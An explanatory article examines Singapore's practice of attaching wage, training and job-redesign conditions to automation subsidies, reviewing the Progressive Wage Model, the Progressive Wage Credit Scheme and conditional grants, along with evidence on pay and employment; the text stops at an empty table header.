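# Tying automation subsidies to wage and training obligations as a policy for the AI transition

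## What does it mean to tie automation subsidies to wages and training?

An automation subsidy is public money that lowers the price a firm pays for machines or software. Governments offer such subsidies because a firm that produces more with the same staff can pay better and charge less. But the firm has no duty to do either. It may keep the gain as profit, and it may need fewer people. Some governments therefore require firms that take the subsidy to raise wages, train their staff or redesign jobs. Singapore has gone furthest in this.

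Singapore's Economic Strategy Review recommended in June 2026 that the government set clear expectations about worker outcomes (such as a pay rise, a redesigned job or completed training) whenever it helps a company adopt AI, and review the support where companies do not deliver. The review's committees, which drew members from business, unions and the community, concluded that AI and automation would let firms "produce more with fewer workers", and that the same growth would create fewer jobs. They opposed slowing AI down to protect existing jobs. In August the trade and industry minister, Tan See Leng, made much the same forecast about growth and jobs, as Liang (2026) reported in *AI will drive Singapore’s economic growth, but may not fuel job creation*.

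### The economic terms

An imaginary cleaning company illustrates the terms economists use here. It employs ten cleaners at $2,000 a month each (all sums are in Singapore dollars). After paying for supplies and other running costs, it has $32,000 a month left, and $20,000 of that goes to wages. It then buys a floor-scrubbing robot that lets six cleaners do the work of ten.

Productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Six people now clean the floors that ten cleaned before, so output per cleaner has risen by two thirds. Displacement is the loss of tasks or jobs to machines or software. It happens if the company dismisses four cleaners (called retrenchment in Singapore) or if four retire and the company doesn't replace them. In the second case, the loss falls on people who would have applied for those jobs.

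The labour share is the fraction of income that goes to workers as pay. In this company it starts at 62.5 per cent. If the owner gives the remaining six cleaners a 10 per cent rise, they earn $13,200 in total, and the labour share drops to about 41 per cent, leaving aside the cost of the robot. Each of the six is better off, and the owner can truthfully report that automation raised wages. Under a subsidy condition based only on the pay of remaining staff, this would count as a success.

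Now suppose that the government paid half the price of the robot. The purchase has additionality if the company would not have made it without the subsidy. If the owner had already decided to buy, the subsidy is deadweight, meaning public money spent on what the firm would have done anyway. The pay rise has to be tested separately, because an owner who struggles to find cleaners might have given the 10 per cent without the grant agreement. A scheme can therefore fund additional machines and deadweight pay rises, or the reverse.

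### Singapore's three parties

The Ministry of Manpower, the Singapore National Employers Federation (SNEF) and the National Trades Union Congress (NTUC), which is the union federation, negotiate most of Singapore's rules on low pay. The ministry is the government department for employment and also issues foreigners' work passes. Under this arrangement, which Singaporeans call tripartism, government, employers and unions draw up policies together and then share the work of carrying them out.

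In practice, the government, unions and employers work through committees. Each sector with a wage ladder has a "tripartite cluster" that sets and revises pay levels and training requirements. For larger questions the three parties form a temporary group, such as the Tripartite Workgroup on Lower-Wage Workers, which produced *Progress Through Solidarity & Dynamism* in 2021. Its members included officials of the manpower and finance ministries, union leaders and employers' representatives. They took ten months to agree on 18 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them. People also move between the parties. Lim Swee Say, who appears below as the chief critic of minimum wages, led NTUC from 2007 to 2015 and then became minister for manpower.

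### Ladder, credit and conditional grant

Singapore uses three instruments that are easy to confuse. Only the conditional grant pays for automation.

| Instrument | Singapore's version | Whom it binds | Who pays | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory wage ladder | Progressive Wage Model (PWM) | Every employer in a licensed trade such as cleaning; in other covered jobs, every employer of foreign workers | The employer, who may pass part of the cost to customers | No new or renewed passes for foreign staff; in licensed trades also warnings, fines or loss of the licence |
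| Wage credit | Progressive Wage Credit Scheme (PWCS) | Nobody; it rewards employers who raise low pay | The employer, with a partial refund from the state | There is no promise to break, but false claims are an offence |
| Conditional grant | Company Training Committee (CTC) Grant | Only firms that apply | The grant covers up to 70 per cent of the project, the firm the rest | The firm cannot collect the grant |

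The PWM is a ladder of job levels, each with minimum pay and training. The first ladder, for cleaners, set minimum monthly pay at $1,000 for general cleaners and $1,600 for supervisors, according to *The Role of Tripartism in Singapore's Progressive Wage Model* (Ho, 2023), a case study to which the ministry, NTUC and SNEF contributed. The state made the ladder a condition of the licences that cleaning and security companies need to operate. In other sectors, it applied the requirements to firms that employ foreign workers. Since September 2022, any such firm has had to pay ladder wages to local employees whose jobs have a ladder, and at least the Local Qualifying Salary (LQS) to all its other local employees, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Expansion of Progressive Wage approach and coverage*. The LQS rose from $1,600 to $1,800 a month in July 2026, under the ministry's *Lower-Wage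 Workers Policy Announcements at COS 2026* (2026). Neither duty applies to a firm that has no foreign staff and needs no licence. The 2021 workgroup estimated that such firms employed up to 18 per cent of full-time lower-wage workers, mostly in businesses with fewer than ten people.

The penalties are stiff on paper, but the Ministry of Manpower rarely imposes the harshest ones. A firm that breaches its licence can be fined, up to $5,000 in the cleaning sector, and in severe cases can lose the licence (SingaporeLegalAdvice, *Progressive Wage Model*). Losing access to work passes could be worse for a shop or restaurant that depends on foreign staff. In a 2024 reply to a member of parliament, the ministry described compliance as high and said it had acted against three employers in three years (*Written Answer to PQ on Enforcement actions taken against companies for flouting*). It prefers to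 educate employers first, and its inspectors had made more than 4,000 visits since 2022, mainly to retail and food firms. Two retailers lost access to work passes in June 2024 after underpaying 12 employees by about $450 a month each (Lee, 2024, *MOM cracks down on errant employers to ensure Progressive Wage Model compliance*).

The Ministry of Manpower's later *Written Answer to PQ on Progressive Wage Model compliance rates* (2025) suggests weaker compliance. It reports that about eight in ten eligible employees received the required pay, and that the ministry does not track whether firms in each sector meet the training requirements.

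The wage credit involves no bargain. According to IRAS's *Progressive Wage Credit Scheme*, employers need not apply. The tax authority reads pay from their contributions to the compulsory savings system and sends the money. For 2026 the state refunds 30 per cent of a qualifying rise. The rise must average at least $100 a month and go to a citizen or permanent resident who earned no more than $3,000 before it and no more than $4,000 after it. If a worker on $2,000 a month gets $200 more from January 2026, the state pays the employer $60 a month, or $720 for the year, and the same again in 2027 if the employer keeps the higher wage. Over two years the worker gains $4,800 in pay and the state covers $1,440 of it. An employer who inflates wages on paper or invents staff can lose the payout and face fines or prison.

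IRAS urges employers to use these years to train people and improve productivity, but a firm that does neither still gets its refund. The credit also covers wage rises that other rules already require. When the LQS went up in July 2026, a firm with foreign staff had to raise the pay of every full-time local worker on $1,600 to $1,800, and such a rise can qualify for the refund. If the aim is to raise those workers' pay, refunding it is deadweight. But the 2021 workgroup asked for the credit to soften the cost to businesses and give them time to adjust, so it might have saved jobs, or made employers more willing to accept the ladders, even where it raised nobody's wage.

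Under the conditional grant, a firm first sets up a Company Training Committee of managers and worker representatives. It then drafts a plan to change how it works, which the worker side must endorse before the firm applies. e2i, the NTUC institute that manages the fund, sets out the terms in *NTUC Company Training Committee (CTC) Grant*. The plan may include equipment, software, consultants and training. In return, the firm commits to at least one benefit for every affected local worker, which can be a career development plan without an immediate pay rise. The firm can claim the money only if it has met its commitments. This is easier to enforce than a clawback, where the state must recover a subsidy it has already paid.

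Because the grant is voluntary, a firm that plans to replace half its staff without discussing it with a union can buy the software with its own money and avoid the grant's obligations. The ladder would still set the pay of any covered workers the firm kept, but it would not stop the firm from cutting jobs.

### Why Singapore has no national minimum wage

For decades Singapore's government relied on foreign investment, growth and light regulation of hiring and firing to raise pay. In the 2000s this stopped working for the lowest-paid workers. The median monthly income of cleaners and labourers fell from $1,044 in 2001 to $954 in 2007. Ho blames much of this on "cheap sourcing", in which cleaning companies won contracts with low bids and then rehired the same workers for less.

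The government first topped up low pay itself, through the Workfare Income Supplement, a permanent scheme launched in 2007. An early conditional grant, the Best Sourcing Initiative, offered companies up to $150,000 if they improved productivity and raised the pay of lower-wage workers by at least 10 per cent. In *Parliament Debate on Inclusive Growth*, Lim, speaking as NTUC's leader, credited the grant with tremendous progress in landscaping. His NTUC colleague Zainal Sapari later called its progress "painfully slow", too slow to affect the industry as a whole. Sapari's verdict deserves more weight because he was admitting the weakness of his own federation's programme. Progress was probably slow because a cleaning company that raised pay could lose its next contract to one that had not. A licence condition removes that problem because it applies to every company at once.

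That argument supports a compulsory wage but does not explain why it should be a ladder, and the committee for the cleaning sector at first considered a single floor of $1,000. Lim had three objections to wage floors. First, some workers would lose their jobs. If the legal minimum is $1,200, a worker now earning $800 is in more danger of dismissal than one earning $1,100, and needs the job at least as much. Second, the minimum would become a maximum, since employers would feel that they had done their duty by paying it. Third, the minimum would fall behind rising prices, because governments take years to agree on each increase.

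Manpower minister Josephine Teo made a more positive case in *why there's no minimum wage in Singapore* (2018). She called the PWM "a ladder not a floor", on which workers earn more as they gain skills or take on larger jobs, and stressed that employers and workers in each sector could both accept the result. The government also worried about older workers. Nearly half of full-time lower-wage workers in 2020 were 55 or older, and most of those had no education beyond secondary school, so the Tripartite Workgroup on Lower-Wage Workers feared they would lose their jobs if pay rose too fast. When an opposition party campaigned for a minimum wage in 2025, minister of state Gan Siow Huang dismissed it as an "easy way out" and defended wages negotiated sector by sector (Tushara, 2025, *PSP's minimum wage idea is 'easy way out'*).

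This reasoning has weaknesses. The bottom rung of a ladder is itself a minimum wage for that sector, and Ho accepts that it carries the same risk to older workers' jobs. The ladder does better against Lim's other two objections, because it has higher rungs and the parties publish increases years ahead. The evidence on minimum wages has also become less worrying. Ho cites reviews of many studies that find little or no effect on total employment, though particular groups, such as the young, can still lose. Ravi Menon, then head of Singapore's central bank, proposed in 2021 to combine a minimum wage with a larger income supplement, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Event Summary 9th IPS Nathan Lecture Series Lecture III*. The LQS, one figure for all sectors, already works much like a national minimum wage for any firm that hires foreigners. The negotiation behind each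 ladder and the training attached to it set Singapore apart more than the lack of a wage floor does.

### Two questions

The value of such schemes as a response to AI depends on whether the conditions change what firms do, rather than leaving the state to pay for machines and pay rises that were coming anyway, and on whether they reach the people whom AI displaces. In October 2026 NTUC's leader, Ng Chee Meng, warned of new structural gaps in the workforce and pointed to the delay new graduates face in finding jobs (Ng Wei Kai, 2026, *New structural gaps are appearing in the workforce*). These graduates are hard to reach through employers because the wage credit applies only to people who worked for one employer for at least three months in the previous year, and the conditional grant covers workers whom a firm already employs.

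## How do Singapore's wage ladders work, and have they raised pay without costing jobs?

The tripartite cluster that negotiates the cleaning ladder includes cleaning companies and the organisations that hire them, alongside the government, NTUC and SNEF. Ho describes surveys, focus groups and much compromise before the parties settle. In *Speech By Minister of State for Manpower Dinesh Vasu Dash* (2026), Dash told parliament that the parties consider productivity and business conditions so that pay growth "does not exceed what the sector or occupation can bear".

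The cluster has published yearly rises up to June 2029, so a company that bids for a three-year contract in 2026 can work out what its staff will cost in the final year. The table gives the minimum wages for full-time cleaners in offices, schools, hospitals and similar places, taken from the Ministry of Manpower's *Progressive Wage Model for the cleaning sector* and, for 2014, from Ho.

| Job level | 2014 | From July 2022 | From July 2026 | From July 2028 |
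|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | $1,600 | $1,967 | $2,870 | $3,210 |
| Multi-skilled cleaner or machine operator | $1,400 | $1,749 | $2,700 | $3,040 |
| Outdoor or healthcare cleaner | $1,200 | $1,530 | $2,495 | $2,835 |
| General or indoor cleaner | $1,000 | $1,312 | $2,080 | $2,420 |

Employers must add a yearly bonus of at least two weeks' basic pay.

The ladder has become flatter. In 2014 a supervisor's minimum was 60 per cent above a general cleaner's. The gap was 38 per cent in July 2026 and will be 33 per cent by July 2028, because every level in the table now rises by the same $170 a year. Equal dollar rises give the lowest paid the largest percentage increase, which suits the government's aim of narrowing income gaps. They also shrink the percentage raise that comes with promotion, so the cleaning ladder increasingly resembles a minimum wage that goes up every July.

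Cleaners need little training. A cleaning company must put each local cleaner through one module on workplace safety and one core module from the national Workforce Skills Qualifications (WSQ) system. A firm that employs its own cleaners can run an in-house programme instead, and on-the-job training can count towards it. Guards had to do far more to climb the security ladder agreed in 2014. An officer needed a year's experience and two further modules to become a senior officer, and the top job required two years as a senior supervisor and three diploma modules.

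The government first applied the ladder through its own purchasing. From April 2013 its agencies hired only cleaning companies with an accreditation that required the ladder. The National Environment Agency, which licenses cleaning companies, then made the ladder compulsory for new contracts in September 2014 and for all contracts a year later. Ladders became compulsory in landscaping in June 2016 and in security that September. A hotel that employs its own cleaners doesn't need a cleaning licence, so the Ministry of Manpower enforces the ladder there through the hotel's access to foreign workers. Cleaners can look up the pay they are due on a government website.

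### A floor for jobs without a ladder

Nine ladders now cover about 150,000 lower-wage workers, more than five times as many as in 2020, according to Dash. Many low-paid jobs still have no ladder, and negotiating a new one takes a long time. For those jobs, the LQS sets a single minimum wage. For example, a logistics firm that employs two foreign technicians, a local cleaner and a local packer, all full-time, must pay the cleaner at least the ladder minimum of $2,080 and the packer, whose job has no ladder, at least the LQS of $1,800.

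About 104,000 workers without a ladder rely on the LQS. It has risen by 29 per cent from $1,400 in September 2022, but it is still low compared with the $2,800 or so that a full-time employee at the 20th percentile earns. Unlike the ladders, the LQS does not require employers to train the workers who receive it, and the government has published no timetable of increases. Petir's *Fighting for Singaporean workers* (2026) records that NTUC's Melvin Yong asked for a timetable and clearer benchmarks in the 2026 budget debate.

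The government offers firms bound by neither rule an accreditation called the Progressive Wage Mark, and requires its own suppliers to hold it. With the Mark included, up to nine in ten full-time lower-wage workers had benefited by August 2024, according to Human Resources Online's *Nine in 10 lower-wage workers in Singapore benefit from Progressive Wage support*. Some critics think these measures came too slowly and still leave people out. Writers in the magazine Jom call the PWM outdated and narrow, and want a universal minimum wage.

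### What the wage credit refunds

The PWCS refunds employers part of these pay rises. The government presented it as temporary help that would shrink each year, but has repeatedly raised the rates above those it planned. IRAS lists the original and revised rates. For workers earning up to $2,500 a month, the government had planned to refund 50 per cent of a qualifying rise in 2022 and 2023, and 30 per cent in 2024. It paid 75 per cent in the first two years and 50 per cent in the third. It raised the 2025 rate from 30 to 40 per cent, and the 2026 rate from 20 to 30 per cent. The 2026 budget also extended the scheme by two years, with a rate of 30 per cent in 2027 and 20 per cent in 2028.

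An employer who raises a worker's pay by $200 a month gets a refund of $720 for 2026. For 2022, the refund would have been $1,800 if the worker was earning less than $2,300. For 2028, it will be $480, and the employer will get it for only one year because the scheme then ends.

From 2027 a pay rise must average at least $200 a month to qualify, up from $100, which will disqualify most scheduled rises in cleaning. IRAS compares a worker's average monthly pay in one calendar year with the average in the year before. A general cleaner on the ladder's minimum averages $1,995 a month in 2026, excluding bonuses and overtime, which is $170 more than in 2025. The employer gets back $612 for 2026 and, under a transitional rule, another $612 for 2027. The cleaner's 2027 rise also averages $170, which is below the new threshold, and the 2028 rise is too small as well. A cleaning company that pays exactly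 what the ladder requires will therefore receive nothing for 2028, the scheme's final year.

Dash said the higher threshold would reward businesses that invest in transformation and in their workers. A large pay rise doesn't prove that a firm has invested in anything, but the change does reduce spending on refunds for rises that employers must give anyway. Some other workers will leave the scheme as their pay passes $3,000, the most the credit covers. The minimum pay for outsourced security officers rises from $2,870 in January 2025 to $3,530 in 2028, according to the Ministry of Manpower (2025).

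Singapore's government paid about $3.6 billion to more than 110,000 employers for wage rises given between 2022 and 2024. The rises went to more than 710,000 workers, so the cost was about $5,000 per worker. The median rise was about $250 a month. In a 2025 speech in parliament, *Progressive Wage Credit Scheme*, opposition MP He Ting Ru pointed out that wage credits began in 2013 as a three-year measure. If the current scheme ends on time, Singapore will have paid them for sixteen years.

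### Did the ladders raise pay?

Cleaners' pay grew faster after the wage ladder began. Hoon Hian Teck, an economist at Singapore Management University (SMU), calculated that average wage growth for cleaners and labourers was 2.6 per cent from 2008 to 2012 and 7.3 per cent in the years that followed. He warned that the number of foreign workers had fallen over the same period, which could also have pushed pay up.

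Government figures also fail to isolate the ladders' effect on pay. *Written Response by Mrs Josephine Teo, Minister for Manpower, to Parliamentary Question* (Teo, 2019) reports that median pay after inflation rose between 2011 and 2016 by 32 per cent for cleaners, 36 per cent for security guards and 16 per cent for landscape workers. Security guards gained the most, yet their ladder became compulsory only in September 2016, near the end of the period. Some security companies may have raised pay early because they knew the requirement was coming, but other factors clearly contributed too.

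A comparison group helps to separate the ladder's effect from those forces. Kenneth Ler, then an honours student at the National University of Singapore (NUS), built one for his thesis, which Ler and Png (2018) summarised for a newspaper in *Ask*. He used difference-in-differences. If cleaners' pay rises by 25 per cent while pay in similar jobs rises by 10 per cent, this method attributes the remaining 15 percentage points to the ladder. He compared cleaners with a weighted mix of other low-wage occupations, such as food preparation workers and kitchen assistants.

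Using wage surveys from 2008 to 2016, Ler estimated that the ladders raised basic pay by 11 per cent in cleaning and 18 per cent in security. In 2016 total pay, which includes overtime and allowances, was 20 per cent higher for cleaners and 15 per cent higher for guards than it would have been without the ladders. Total pay took longer to rise than basic pay. Ler and Png suspect that some employers at first recovered money by cutting the customary thirteenth-month payment, allowances and overtime, and later restored them.

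The estimate for cleaners is more reliable than the one for guards, because cleaning companies had been under a compulsory ladder for at least a year when the data ended, while security companies had been under one for four months at most.

The method could also understate the effect on cleaners. Malay Mail (2014) reported a prediction that employers in similar trades would have to match the new $1,000 floor or lose workers to cleaning. If restaurants raised kitchen assistants' pay for that reason, the ladder lifted pay in both groups, and Ler's subtraction removed part of the ladder's effect.

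Interviews from the same years support the view that the policy raised pay. For *Singapore's restructuring of low-wage work* (2018), Ng, Ng and Lee interviewed seven managers, four supervisors and ten cleaners in the food and beverage trade twice each between September 2014 and January 2016. The managers and supervisors said cleaners' pay had risen from $750 or $800 a month to more than the legal minimum, which was then $1,060. Managers readily admitted that they paid this because the law required it. One said his company had been short of cleaners for ten years, but "salary never go up because everybody pay only this salary". He said this changed when the PWM and licensing came in.

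His remark addresses the main rival explanation, that scarce labour would have raised pay anyway. By his account, scarcity alone had not done so for a decade. The sample was small, though, and the managers came mostly from well-run companies, some of them leaders in their trade. The cleaners whom the researchers found by other routes described worse treatment. Most did not get the 45-minute break the law requires. One had lost money for taking sick leave, and another worked ten hours a day, six days a week, for $1,200 a month. A ladder that fixes monthly pay gives employers a reason to lengthen the working day, and a survey of monthly pay would not show the extra hours.

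There is much less evidence for the ladders and the wider LQS that came in from 2022. The Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Effect of PWM Wage Levels* (2026) reports that income at the 20th percentile rose by 10.1 per cent after inflation from 2021 to 2025, against 7.4 per cent at the median. Mothership (2026) quotes the manpower minister's figures for 2020 to 2025 as 15 per cent for lower-wage workers and 8.3 per cent at the median. Starting the comparison a year earlier more than doubles the gap in growth between low-paid workers and the median. If both figures for the low-paid describe the same group, its income grew by more than 4 per cent between 2020 and 2021 alone, while the median grew by less than 1 per cent. That was a rebound from the pandemic year, before the expansion of September 2022. Low-paid workers still gained on the median after 2021, but only modestly, and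 Yong told parliament that median pay had recently begun to outpace low pay again.

The Ministry of Manpower's *Wage Adjustments and Adoption of NWC Guidelines for Lower-Wage Employees 2024* (2025) surveyed 5,348 private employers with at least ten staff on whether they followed the pay guidelines of the National Wages Council, a tripartite body that recommends yearly rises. After allowing for firm size and other differences, it found that firms in sectors with ladders were more likely than manufacturers to follow the guidelines, and concluded that this affirmed the ladders' positive effect. The finding is close to circular, because a cleaning company that obeyed the law would usually have met the guideline anyway. The council recommended 5.5 to 7.5 per cent, with a minimum rise of about $100 for firms that were doing well, while the cleaning ladder raised a general cleaner's minimum by almost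 11 per cent in July 2024. The result confirms that firms comply, but it does not show how much pay would have risen without a ladder.

### Does the wage credit raise pay too?

Nobody appears to have tested whether the PWCS leads employers to give rises they would not otherwise have given. The closest study concerns the PWCS's predecessor, the Wage Credit Scheme. In *Impact of Foreign Worker Levy Rebate and Wage Credit Scheme* (2022), trade ministry economists Lum and Ong matched firms that received payouts during the pandemic with similar firms that did not, and compared them before and after the payments. The payouts made firms about 6 percentage points less likely to fall behind on their bills and raised their employment by 7 per cent.

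The second figure is hard to believe. When Lum and Ong split firms by size, the payouts slightly reduced employment in firms with up to ten staff and raised it by only 1 per cent in firms with 11 to 50. Those two groups made up about nine in ten recipients, so the large average must come from bigger firms. Lum and Ong could not build a proper comparison for bigger firms because more than 97 per cent of them had received a payout.

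The study measured what firms did with cash they received for past rises. It did not test whether the scheme had caused those rises. The 97 per cent figure suggests that almost every larger employer gives some worker a qualifying rise in a normal year, so a subsidy for any such rise will pay for a lot of ordinary pay growth. That scheme covered workers on up to $5,000 a month. The PWCS stops at $3,000, which should reduce the waste but can't eliminate it.

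Two other findings point weakly the other way. *Labor Market Institutions and the Incidence of Payroll Taxation* (2021) studied the sharp fall in Singapore's payroll tax rate when workers turn 60. Their pay rose a good deal and their employment did not change, so employers passed much of the saving on to workers. Employers might do the same with a wage credit, although a lasting tax cut differs from a refund that expires after two years. The ministry's wage survey also found that the share of firms raising low pay fell from 81.3 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2024, the year the main refund rate dropped from 75 to 50 per cent. The ministry attributes the 2023 peak to the rising cost of living, and the survey cannot separate that effect from the effect of the refund rate.

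### Did cleaners and guards lose their jobs?

Ler's thesis found no sign of job losses. Using labour force surveys from 2011 to 2016, he estimated that employment rose by 24 per cent among cleaners and 11 per cent among guards, relative to their comparison groups. Neither estimate is statistically significant. The data are too noisy to distinguish a 24 per cent increase from zero, so they could also hide a moderate loss.

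Ler and Png themselves raise a further problem, which is that workers may switch occupations. Suppose there are 1,000 cleaners and 1,000 kitchen assistants, and 100 assistants become cleaners because of the ladder. Cleaning employment rises by 10 per cent and kitchen employment falls by 10 per cent. Ler's method would then show that the ladder had raised cleaning employment by 20 per cent, although the total number of jobs had not changed. Switching could also hide dismissals. If 50 existing cleaners lost their jobs while 100 assistants moved in, cleaning employment would still grow.

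When an MP asked in 2019 for studies of the PWM's effect on jobs, Teo cited none and said it was difficult to attribute changes in employment to the PWM alone. She pointed instead to a national unemployment rate of about 3 per cent. But Singapore had only about 55,000 local cleaners in 2012, so the national rate would hardly have moved even if a tenth of them had lost their jobs. Ho's review, *The Growing Scope and Impact of the Progressive Wage Model* (2023), concludes that the model narrowed the wage gap "without reducing employment", but the outcomes in his case study are mostly before-and-after comparisons of pay, which are weak evidence about jobs.

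Still, nobody has found evidence of heavy job losses. One good reason not to expect them is that Singapore caps the share of foreigners in a firm's workforce, and it tightened the caps from 2012, just as the first ladder appeared. The ladder raised the pay of local cleaners only, so without a cap an employer could have replaced them with cheaper foreign cleaners. An employer at the cap cannot do this, and if it dismisses a local worker, it may have to give up a foreign one as well. Ler and Png accept that the cap could have prevented job losses that a ladder would cause elsewhere.

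Cleaners were also scarce. A supervisor told Ng and colleagues in December 2014 that dish collectors were in such demand that "once you release one, they will be snapped up". His company paid $1,100 and some rivals paid $1,200, when the legal minimum was $1,060. A wage floor slightly below what companies already pay will eliminate few jobs, but it will not raise pay much at those companies either. The labour market has stayed tight since. Mothership reported that in December 2025 unemployment among residents was 2.9 per cent and vacancies outnumbered jobseekers. Singapore has not yet tried its expanded ladders in a long slump.

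Contracts also protected jobs. Ng and colleagues found that many buyers of cleaning services still specified a minimum number of cleaners. A company with such a contract could not respond to higher wages by cutting staff below that number, even if it owned machines that could do the work. This saved jobs but held back productivity. If more buyers pay for how clean the floors are rather than for a number of cleaners, as the government would like, some of that protection will disappear.

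Economists disagree about how much power Singapore's employers have over wages. In a competitive market, a company that pays less than the going rate loses its staff, and a minimum wage above that rate destroys jobs. But economists at NUS argue that some employers in Singapore can hold pay below what workers produce, in which case a wage floor can raise pay out of profits without reducing employment. The payroll tax study, however, describes Singapore's labour market as more competitive than any other in the research it reviewed. In cleaning, the evidence favours the NUS economists. Cleaners' pay stayed flat through ten years of labour shortage, which does not fit the competitive model. Older cleaners also preferred to stay at a familiar workplace near home even when a new contractor took over, which gave employers some power over them.

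The cleaning ladder plausibly raised pay in its early years without large job losses, but the evidence is limited to one thesis and a small set of interviews, and circumstances were favourable. The minimums have risen much faster since then. A general cleaner's minimum wage rose by 59 per cent between July 2022 and July 2026, and no comparable study appears to cover those years.

### Did training and productivity rise, or only pay?

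The government and NTUC defend the PWM as more than a pay rise. They say workers train, become more productive and move up the ladder, which pays for the higher wages. There is far less evidence for this part of their argument.

Ng and colleagues concluded that the ladder had raised the entry wage but had not moved individual workers up. Managers provided only the minimum one-time training. Some avoided paying supervisors $1,600 by making them "team leaders" on $1,200. Others reset wages and leave to the minimum when a cleaning contract passed to a new company and the same cleaners stayed on. Ho thinks such resets have since become less harmful because the minimum rises every year. He also cites the economist Linda Lim, who observed that employers tended to give higher-level jobs to younger foreign workers instead of training older local ones.

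Results look better in security, at least according to Lim Swee Say, one of the model's founders. He recalled that some people expected only 70 per cent of guards to meet the new skills requirements, and that more than 90 per cent did. But passing a course is weak evidence that a guard does the job better.

Single courses seem to raise wages only slightly. The trade ministry study *Returns To Singapore Workforce Skills Qualifications (WSQ) Training* found that people who earned single certificates had real wages 0.8 per cent higher the year after training than a comparison group, while those who completed a full qualification earned 5.8 per cent more. The study covered WSQ trainees in general, not just cleaners. For a general cleaner earning $2,080, a gain of 0.8 per cent would be about $17 a month, a tenth of the $170 a month that the ladder now adds every July, so the required module can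 hardly be what lets employers afford the rise. The government has drawn a similar lesson in a related scheme. Dash announced that a yearly training award of $800 for low-paid workers would go only to those who complete full qualifications, because these lead to better outcomes.

Some firms became more productive, mostly by using machines. Six of the seven managers whom Ng and colleagues interviewed had used government grants for technology such as dishwashers and tablets for taking orders. They also said that higher legal wages had pushed them to redesign jobs and make working hours more flexible. If they are right, the official account has causation partly backwards, because pay rose first and firms then looked for ways to afford it. The grants were separate from the wage ladder, so the ladder alone can't explain why firms bought the machines.

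Singh (2026), the opposition leader at the last election, questioned the PWCS in parliament. In *Speech by Pritam Singh On Progressive Wage Credit Scheme*, he asked for an account of what employers had done about training, transformation and productivity in return for billions of dollars. He doubted that some employers could do much. For example, cleaners of public housing estates sweep corridors on many floors, and no affordable robot can yet climb the stairs between them. He argued that if the state simply wanted to help businesses pay higher wages, it should say so.

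Dash replied with examples. ISS, a cleaning company that received the credit, now runs more than 130 cleaning robots, and one of its healthcare cleaners has learned to operate disinfection equipment. Sushi Express uses machines that mould a piece of sushi in under 15 seconds. Dash gave no productivity figures across the firms that received the credit, and said that higher pay for low-wage workers was a key objective in itself. That is a fair defence of a wage subsidy, but in making it he conceded much of Singh's point.

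### Employers' complaints about cost

Employers worried from the start that they could not pass higher wages on to their customers. A former ministry official told Ho that many cleaning companies had signed long contracts in which wages were the main cost, and could not easily reprice them halfway through. The published schedule and the licence partly address this problem, because every bidder now knows the future minimums and no licensed rival can legally pay less. But managers at two large cleaning companies told Ng and colleagues that, in the early years, buyers still gave contracts to the cheapest bidder and companies that followed the rules risked losing work.

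When an MP asked in February 2026 how the ladders had affected business costs, the Ministry of Manpower answered that lower-wage workers account for a modest share of a typical firm's wage bill, and that wages are only one of its costs, alongside rent and utilities. This is true of a bank or a software company, and two of the restaurant managers Ng and colleagues interviewed considered rent a bigger problem than wages. But a cleaning company mostly sells the labour of low-paid staff, so the ladders raise its costs much more. The yearly wage bill for ten general cleaners on the minimum goes up by $20,400 every July. The ministry's wage survey found that firms with a larger share of low-paid staff were less likely to follow the national pay guidelines.

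The ministry also points to the wage credit, which employers' allies want extended. In February 2026, one MP asked whether it could become a long-term feature. The Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Making PWCS a more long term feature* (2026) said the scheme was meant for a transition and was under review. Days later, the budget extended it to 2028. In May, Yong asked what would follow, and the ministry's *Written Answer to PQ on Further Support to Employers* (2026) said it was "premature to discuss plans beyond 2028". Cleaning companies that pay only the ladder's minimum will lose the credit sooner, as their last refund will be for 2027.

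## What do Singapore firms promise in return for automation grants, and what have workers received?

The wage credit rewards employers for raising pay, with no conditions on how they run the business. A grant for machines or software can come with more conditions, since firms have to apply and officials can refuse. In February 2025 Jean See, a nominated member of parliament, asked whether the government would make training a condition of its business grants. The Ministry of Manpower replied in its *Written Answer to PQ on Inclusion of Workforce Training Outcomes* (2025) that firms already had to commit to worker outcomes under the grants most closely linked to workforce transformation, such as the CTC Grant and the Enterprise Development Grant. It did not mention the Productivity Solutions Grant, which far more firms have used.

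### What each scheme asks of the firm

The CTC Grant places the strictest obligations on firms because it requires a benefit for every affected local worker. The benefit can be a pay rise, a career development plan or a regular skills allowance. e2i decides how much to fund by weighing the project's cost against the outcomes the firm offers workers. A career development plan must name a job role, its salary range and the skills it requires, and the worker then trains for that role. The plan is meant to lead to higher pay, but the published rules do not require the firm to promote anyone. A technician could complete the training and stay on the old wage, and the firm would apparently still have met the grant's terms.

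Enterprise Singapore, the state agency that helps local companies grow, has offered the Enterprise Development Grant since 2018. The grant covers up to half the cost of a project. Since April 2020, firms have had to commit to outcomes for workers, under a change announced in Enterprise Singapore's *Enterprise Development Grant (EDG)* (2019). Applicants forecast how local workers will benefit through higher pay, new jobs, redesigned jobs or training, but they don't need a committee or a union signature.

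That "or" makes the condition easy to meet. A food manufacturer that buys a packing robot has to teach somebody to run it, and Enterprise Singapore includes training staff to use the new equipment among the things an automation project can cover. Under the published wording, the manufacturer could offer that training as a worker outcome. Enterprise Singapore's officers may press for more when they assess an application, but this is not in the public rules.

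Enterprise Singapore tries to avoid paying for projects that firms have already decided on. A firm is ineligible if it started work, paid a supplier or signed a contract before it applied. This rule excludes the most obvious deadweight, but a firm that decided on a project months earlier can still be eligible if it waited to sign.

The Productivity Solutions Grant pays part of the price of pre-approved products, such as an ordering system for restaurants or software for managing staff. Small and medium-sized firms took up more than 77,000 of these grants between April 2018 and September 2021. An MP, Abdul Samad, then asked how many workers had received pay rises as a result. The Ministry of Trade and Industry replied in its *Written reply to PQ on Productivity Solutions Grant* (2021) that recipients did not have to report pay rises. The ministry expected the products to raise productivity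 and so make better pay possible. As a proxy, it offered the growth in Singaporeans' median income, which was 3.7 per cent a year after inflation from 2016 to 2019, although the grant did not exist for most of that period.

Tax relief seems to require even less of firms. Under the Enterprise Innovation Scheme, a firm can deduct from its taxable income several times what it spends on certain activities, which now include adopting AI. The relief depends on this spending and does not appear to require any outcome for workers. An earlier scheme of this kind, the Productivity and Innovation Credit, gave firms large deductions or cash for buying equipment and training staff until it ended in 2018. Some firms inflated their invoices or claimed for purchases they had never made.

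| Scheme | What the state offers | What the firm promises workers | How the state checks |
|---|---|---|---|
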